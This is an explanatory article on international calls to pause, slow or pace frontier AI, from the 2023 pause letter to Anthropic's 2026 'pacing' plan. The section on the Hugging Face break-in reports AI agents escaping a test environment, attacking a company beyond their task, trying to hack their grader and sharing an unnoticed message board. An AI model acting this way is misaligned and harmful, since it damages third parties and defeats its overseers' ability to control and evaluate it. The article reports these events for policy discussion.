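# Calls for international coordination on frontier AI, from the 2023 pause letter to the United Nations

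## What is frontier AI, and what would it mean to pause, slow or limit it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, each of which can write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The term also covers systems that are still in training or that a company uses only in-house. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, AI company staff and heads of government have called for limits on how far or how fast these systems advance, and many of them want states to agree on those limits. Some want development to stop, others want it to slow down, and many would leave the pace alone but forbid particular uses.

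### How companies make a frontier model

Engineers do not write a frontier model line by line. They set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, and an algorithm tunes those numbers on examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the work in stages. (Governments asked for this assessment at a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed, and it recommends no particular policy.)

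Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. Next, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm corrects the model's weights after each mistake. This stage is expensive and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Before deploying the model, they add software around it, such as a chat window, filters against harmful requests and access to a web browser. A company can also deploy a new model internally, for its own staff, without launching it publicly. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about this internal use.

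The three ingredients that matter are therefore chips, data and algorithms. Most proposals for limits focus on chips because people can count the computation they perform. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that the largest training run for which it has a figure, that of the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Eight billion people each doing one multiplication every second would need about two billion years to match it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months.

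The need for so much computation largely explains why so few companies develop frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI finds that training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. By its estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and SpaceXAI, the smallest user of the five, about 600,000. A company with one million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

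Few countries outside the United States and China have technology companies that can spend on this scale. In a 2025 count, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributed over half of the known large models to American developers and a quarter, a growing share, to Chinese ones. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, helps developers that are behind catch up. It can pass on much of the stronger model's skill at a small fraction of the cost, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

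According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. A rule that applied only to those five developers would leave out a lot of AI hardware.

### The risks that people cite

People who call for limits most often mention three risks. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm on a huge scale, for example by a group that gets a model's help in making a biological weapon. Loss of control would mean that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Concentration of power would mean a company using AI to entrench a monopoly, or politicians using it against their opponents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs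 the international assessment, complained in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that this last risk gets too little attention.

Much of the argument in 2026 is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. The worry is that if each model helps to build the next one faster, the people who test and correct models may fall behind. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

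The term "recursive self-improvement" has a wide and a narrow sense, which causes confusion. Anthropic's article uses it only for an AI system designing and developing its successor without human help, and says of this that "we are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant the wide sense. That sense is more useful for most of this debate, because human oversight comes under pressure well before AI development proceeds without humans.

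### Five kinds of limit

"Pause AI" and "slow down AI" can refer to at least five different demands, which differ in what has to stop and who can lift the limit.

| Demand | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | A named activity, such as training models above a certain level | Use of existing models, smaller training runs, safety research | The calendar |
| Conditional prohibition | Development of a named kind of AI, such as superintelligence | Work on less capable systems | A judgement that the conditions hold |
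| Cap on size | Training runs above a compute threshold | Runs below it, and better algorithms | A decision by the parties to raise or drop the number |
| Speed limit (pacing) | Each next step, until a wait or a check is over | Development, at a lower rate | Each wait ends by itself or on an evaluator's approval; lawmakers or companies can drop the rule |
| Red line | One use or one behaviour | All other development, at any speed | Normally nothing, since the ban has no end date |

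The timed pause is the oldest of these in the current debate. Signatories of a 2023 open letter wanted a six-month halt, according to Gizmodo. That is short compared with the work it would interrupt. Epoch AI estimates that training runs become uneconomic only beyond about nine months, and that frontier runs have been lengthening towards that limit. A company can pause voluntarily, while a pause imposed by governments is usually called a moratorium. Either kind ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then.

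A conditional prohibition reverses that arrangement, because it stays in force until someone shows that it is safe to lift. The best-known example is a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. By the institute's count, the statement had gathered 71,390 signatures. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only if the public strongly supported doing so and most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The statement is deliberately brief and doesn't name a body to decide when these conditions are met, though that body would have a great deal of power over how long the ban lasted. The ban would also be hard to apply, because nobody can inspect a half-finished training run and tell reliably whether the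 result will count as superintelligence.

Caps on the size of training runs appeal to treaty drafters partly because a developer can work out before a run begins whether it will cross the threshold. But a fixed threshold covers more models as runs grow. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 Epoch AI knew of more than 30. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach a cap set at twice the size of today's largest run in about five months. A cap on pre-training alone would also leave other routes to progress open. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers a question. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on which computation it counts.

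Pacing is the demand that people most often mistake for a pause. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

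Anthropic is starting with a modest limit of its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow. In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes to require by law. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effect depends on how often new models arrive and how much each one would have sped up the work. Fourteen days is short compared with a training run that lasts for months, but 90 days might be a substantial delay.

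Some supporters of pacing do not ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July 2026 statement in which employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case they are ever needed. A person could sign it while thinking the present speed is fine, so the signatures are evidence of support for building these tools but only weak evidence of support for using them now.

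Red lines forbid particular uses or behaviours of AI rather than limiting how fast it is developed. In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand staff at those two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Anthropic's limits were conditions that one company set for one customer. A red line between states would be a shared promise to forbid the same thing everywhere, and it could cover an AI system's behaviour, such as copying itself to other computers without permission, as well as its use. A developer could respect every red line and still train larger models as fast as it liked, and a government could still use an existing model for surveillance during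 a pause on training.

The limits also apply at different stages of a model's life. A cap applies to the training run, while most bans on uses apply after deployment. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies between the two, to work inside the company that a rule on public releases alone would not cover.

### Four degrees of international coordination

Any of the five limits could exist in one country alone. People who call for international coordination may mean anything from a telephone line to a new world body.

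Talks and incident hotlines are the lightest form of coordination. Governments exchange information and can contact each other when an AI system causes trouble across a border, but they accept no limits on what they build. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Shared testing standards go further. States or companies agree on which dangers to test for and how, so that results are comparable across countries, but each government still decides what to do about a model that fails. Amodei's plan includes common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and evaluators with much the same access as employees, who could examine the training process as well as the finished model.

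In a binding treaty, states accept a legal duty, such as keeping training runs on their territory below a cap, and each must then impose that duty on its own companies. A treaty can still rely on each state to report on its own compliance. An international agency with inspectors can check compliance on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Gizmodo has reported that OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, although "watchdog" could equally describe an office that only collects reports.

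Governments need not go through these degrees in order. Bengio told Transformer in early 2026 that he did not expect treaties to come out of that year's summit in India, but that informal coordination at such meetings was useful. He also thought an agreement was in countries' rational interest, because each wants the others to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear risks.

The amount of coordination a limit needs depends a good deal on how easily others can see a breach. If a government breaks a promise not to use AI for mass surveillance, journalists or its own officials may expose it. A training run above an agreed cap is harder to notice, because the data centre may look like any other busy one from the outside.

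## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what became of it?

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The press reported on it a week later. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed early, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures. A few of the early names were false because the text leaked before its launch and someone added people who had never signed, so the institute tightened its checks.

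### What the signatories wanted

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter contains no end date and no test for resuming training. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), staff conceded that the work they had in mind would take longer than six months. They hoped that companies would stop racing one another for long enough to agree on how to proceed more safely.

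The letter called for a pause that was public and verifiable and that included "all key actors". The institute's staff believed that the companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to rivals. A pause that included every key actor would address that fear, but only if each company could see that the others had stopped. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

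During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It is hard to see how anyone could have met that standard in six months for models that, by the letter's own description, not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. But the signatories did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting it, so companies could have resumed training after six months without agreeing on any protocols.

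The signatories also wanted developers to help governments build institutions that would outlast the pause, including regulators for AI and a system for tracking the most capable models and large pools of computing power. They called for watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Part of the letter's argument came from OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now."

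Under the letter's proposal, people could keep using GPT-4 and every other AI system on the market, and researchers could keep training smaller models. Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people wrongly took it for a ban on AI research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another signatory, thought that GPT-5 was "essentially the only thing" it would have paused. He said in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that he mildly regretted signing because so many people had misread it.

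The pause would also have allowed work that built on GPT-4. OpenAI was then connecting the model to the internet and to other software through plugins. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that such additions had "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter left out, The Decoder (2023) reported. He had a point, because a model that can browse the web and run code can do more harm than the same model in a chat window, and adding these abilities doesn't require training a larger model.

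### No measure, no states, no verifier

There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, raised this problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman similarly complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Digital Trends. The institute answered that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. OpenAI had not published the training compute of GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit. Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, noted that it was also unclear whether the pause Musk had endorsed covered work on robots and self-driving cars at Tesla, where he was chief executive.

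The signatories addressed laboratories and turned to governments only as a fallback. The letter does not list the key actors or mention any particular country. A US moratorium would have bound OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Chinese laboratories would have needed one from the Chinese government, and the signatories did not explain how governments would come to act together. Six months later, in an interview with Semafor (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*), MIT professor and institute president Max Tegmark suggested that each government should first gain control over its own companies. Governments would then talk to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about nuclear war.

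Drawing the line at GPT-4 also treated companies unequally. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI, which had the strongest model, while its competitors could keep training until they caught up. Some signatories worked for those competitors, including Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The institute responded to such worries by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right, but the letter asked for *at least* six months, and a longer pause would give competitors more time.

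The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but did not name anyone to verify it. The obvious tool was a system for tracking large pools of computing power, which they listed among the things still to be built. This soon mattered because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was training GPT-5. An early version of the letter included the claim that it already was, and analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had concluded the same in February from Nvidia's sales figures. Altman denied it in April. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close" to starting.

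In September 2023 Marcus observed that GPT-5 seemed to be paused, and guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI. If Altman's statements were true, the company roughly did what the letter asked on GPT-5 without agreeing to it. This did little for the signatories' purpose, because OpenAI had promised nothing that a rival could rely on, and Google was meanwhile developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be Google's most powerful system yet.

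### Objections and replies

Within a day of the first reports, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted that critics were attacking the letter on several grounds. Some thought the pause impossible, others thought it undesirable, and a few wanted something much stricter.

Bill Gates doubted that asking "one particular group" to pause would solve anything. He said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January, so he was not neutral, but his question about other countries was fair. The technology investor Daniel Petre said more bluntly that there was "no way" the Chinese or the Russians would stop.

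Tegmark replied that lobbyists exaggerate the problem of China to derail regulation. He said China had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the United States had, and its Communist Party would not want a Chinese company to build a superintelligence that could overthrow it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, added in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that China already made developers get approval before releasing a chatbot. These are decent reasons to think that Beijing could hold back Chinese laboratories, but weaker evidence that it would choose to do so just after American ones had stopped, which is what Petre doubted.

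Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling". He thought they had implied that only they cared about humanity, and so had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Tegmark's account partly supports this. He told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal was to let people discuss slowing down without fear of being called Luddites. A developer who took the letter as a practical proposal might reasonably feel annoyed by that, though a public appeal can be sincere even if the people making it expect it to fail.

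Hoffman also argued, according to Business Insider, that engineers built cars before anyone knew about seat belts or crumple zones, and that people would still be travelling by horse if they had refused to drive without these features. The comparison works for technologies whose early failures are small enough to learn from, but the signatories worried that frontier AI might not be one of them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, objected to the pause in principle. In their recorded conversation *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023), LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. He also thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, and compared designing safeguards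 for it now to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

Ng added that better models would help many people in education and health care, and a pause would delay that help. If human-level AI was 50 years away, a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve very little. Ng considered a voluntary pause impractical in such a competitive business and a compulsory one worse, because governments would be slowing a technology they did not understand. He also rejected the institute's preferred precedent, the pause in recombinant DNA research. Biologists halted some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules for resuming them at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Ng thought this was wise because a virus can escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to do the same.

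Later in the same conversation, LeCun weakened the case against the letter by saying that GPT-4 and OpenAI's other releases were product development, not research. The letter targeted the successors of those products, so the disagreement is largely about timing. LeCun would step in when a small trial revealed real harm, while the signatories wanted developers to be confident a model was safe before they trained it. The argument from distance also depends on the forecast of decades, which is harder to defend in 2026, when Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic.

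Researchers whose work the letter cited in support made a very different complaint. The letter's first reference is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the real harms were already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from these harms and helped companies by exaggerating what their products could do. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their systems produce.

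The institute replied that it also cared about present harms, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. That reply is a better defense of the institute than of the letter, which asked for a halt only to the training of future models. Still, Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". It also called for liability and watermarking, and they themselves endorsed watermarking.

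Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years, refused to sign, arguing that the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) conceded that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But the essay argued that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would be left alive to learn from it. It called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. The essay also said that these states should be willing to destroy from the air any forbidden data centre built by a country outside the agreement.

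Unlike the letter, Yudkowsky's plan includes a quantity to measure, duties for states, and a means of enforcement, but it also risks war. Readers who discussed the extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear conflict. One of them said the main question was how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, since the plan makes sense to somebody who puts the probability above 99% but is "absolutely insane" to somebody who puts it below 20%.

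### What happened next

No laboratory paused. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and had invested vast sums in the infrastructure for training larger models.

The Future of Life Institute had first sought a voluntary pause by a few companies, but it soon turned to governments. In April 2023 it published a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, with seven recommendations, including national AI agencies and rules on access to computing power. By September it wanted governments to register large stocks of computing hardware and license the most powerful systems, according to its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Aguirre told Axios that month that the coming British summit on AI safety was the best hope of "slowing down" AI, and that China had to play a leading part.

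Governments did act in the letter's first year. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries promised at the British summit to cooperate on safe AI, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run or capped its size. It is hard to tell how much of this action the letter caused. Marcus gave it "some credit" for the attention that politicians were paying to AI, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also drawing plenty of attention, and the European Union began drafting its law before the letter appeared.

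Some campaigners kept calling for a pause. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and lobbies for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a much smaller request than the pause letter in its Statement on AI Risk. The signatories of this 22-word sentence hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as professors at Chinese universities. Bengio and Russell signed this text too.

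The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that people might object to small details in a longer text, and hoped that others would now think about policies. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail attracted the chief executives, since they could stress the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. This is plausible, because Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance but signed a one-sentence statement that had none. Still, the statement, unlike the letter, put the heads of three leading laboratories on record as worried about extinction, so after May 2023 nobody could credibly say that only outsiders had that concern.

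In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a halt again in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, this time proposing a conditional prohibition instead of a timed pause.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
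| Who must act | AI laboratories, or governments if they fail | Not specified | Not specified |
| End of the limit | After at least six months | No limit proposed | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Who checks | Not specified | Nothing to check | Not specified |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Absent from the list of notable signatories at launch |

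The new terms drop the letter's arbitrary six months, but "superintelligence" is no easier to measure than "more powerful than GPT-4", and there is still nobody to verify compliance. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Regulators treat new medicines this way, and a company may not sell one until trials show that it is safe. Drug companies know how to run those trials, but as long as nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe, the requirement works as a ban.

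A wider range of people signed the statement than had signed the letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The institute's list of open letters now shows 134,015, while a copy of the statement's own page shows 71,390.

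The institute also released a poll of Americans. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that figure counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom may have had no opinion or wanted only light regulation. The 64% is better evidence of support for the statement's proposal.

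## What did AI companies and their staff ask for in 2026, and did anything slow down?

In 2023 most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the leading AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their own employees asked for help preparing to slow down, and by mid-September several chief executives were saying AI development should be slower. A security failure at OpenAI that summer had given them a concrete example of their concerns.

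### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could conduct cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei later described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the group also tried to hack the grader scoring its performance.

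The AI commentator Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. This became known only after the break-in.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast could easily be wrong. The message board is harder to dismiss because OpenAI had apparently overlooked it for months. Amodei also wrote that similar but milder incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

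### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, the week after news of the break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The number soon rose to 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

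The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society may therefore need a way to gain time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

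They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify the tools. Some explained separately what they had in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to reveal more about how they train frontier models and use them internally, and he wanted governments to become able to verify an international agreement. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

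This wording let people with different aims sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who also signed opposed any halt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The phrase "address emerging risks", for example, could refer to models that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Because of the ambiguity, nobody can tell from the signatures how many employees fear extinction. Still, the signatories were more specific than those of the one-sentence May 2023 statement, since they said who should act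 and which kind of AI development worried them.

By one count on the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages use headcounts from LinkedIn, which probably include many people who do no research. Many senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but SpaceXAI was notably absent.

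Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every company would prefer that they all slow down, each has a reason to carry on, because doing so lets it take the lead if its rivals slow down and keeps it from falling behind if they don't. They all end up in a race that none of them wanted. This is why employees asked a government for help, even though their companies could slow down at any time.

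Within six weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

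### Amodei's plan

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Coxon said that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the probability above 10% within ten years.

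Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what could go wrong.

Amodei also explained why he now supported slowing down, which he had thought made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or conduct cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Slowing down to make them safer would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models show these behaviours, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

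That is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker reply to the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and build systems for tracking computing power. People could have done that work while the models were still weak, and in July 2026 Amodei himself signed a letter complaining that the tools did not exist.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

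The first is for each frontier company to host a permanent team of outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess its models. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

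In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government support to do this, partly because of competition law.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei described three levels of agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

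1. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them.
2. A commitment to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Each level is harder to agree on than the last because each government has to give up and reveal more. Neither the United States nor China gains much from letting the public make biological weapons. Shared testing would require each country to tell a rival something about its best models, and a speed limit would restrict the research that each side hopes will put it ahead. Amodei argued that a country gives up relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles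 but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might both accept a cap, but missiles are much easier to count than improvements in algorithms.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) noted that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay within a day. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would bring them in too. OpenAI also put off its stock market flotation, saying it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared, and President Trump pushed back against the idea.

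### Is the plan self-serving?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked all its rivals to slow down. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the same article, said Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Trent was harsher, writing that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

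A rule that stops others from catching up can benefit the leading company, but it could still be a good rule, and companies behind Anthropic also supported it. Karpf's objection to the evaluators is more damaging. Bank supervisors have influence because a government can punish the bank, whereas evaluators invited by a company cannot penalize it. They could still publish their findings if the company had agreed to that in advance.

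Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers this objection. He proposed that the law require frontier companies to admit evaluators. They would also have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and undergo tests by the government or by organisations it licenses. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for all this, although a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

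Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

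### Why competitors cannot simply agree

American competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two car makers agree to delay their new models, customers lose the benefit of competition between them. Two AI companies that agree to train more slowly may be doing much the same. A good motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

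Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, according to the Associated Press. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different things. A company can bring in evaluators, hold back a model or move staff to safety work without consulting anyone, but it cannot promise a rival that it will slow down if the rival does too. Exchanging such promises would get companies out of the prisoner's dilemma.

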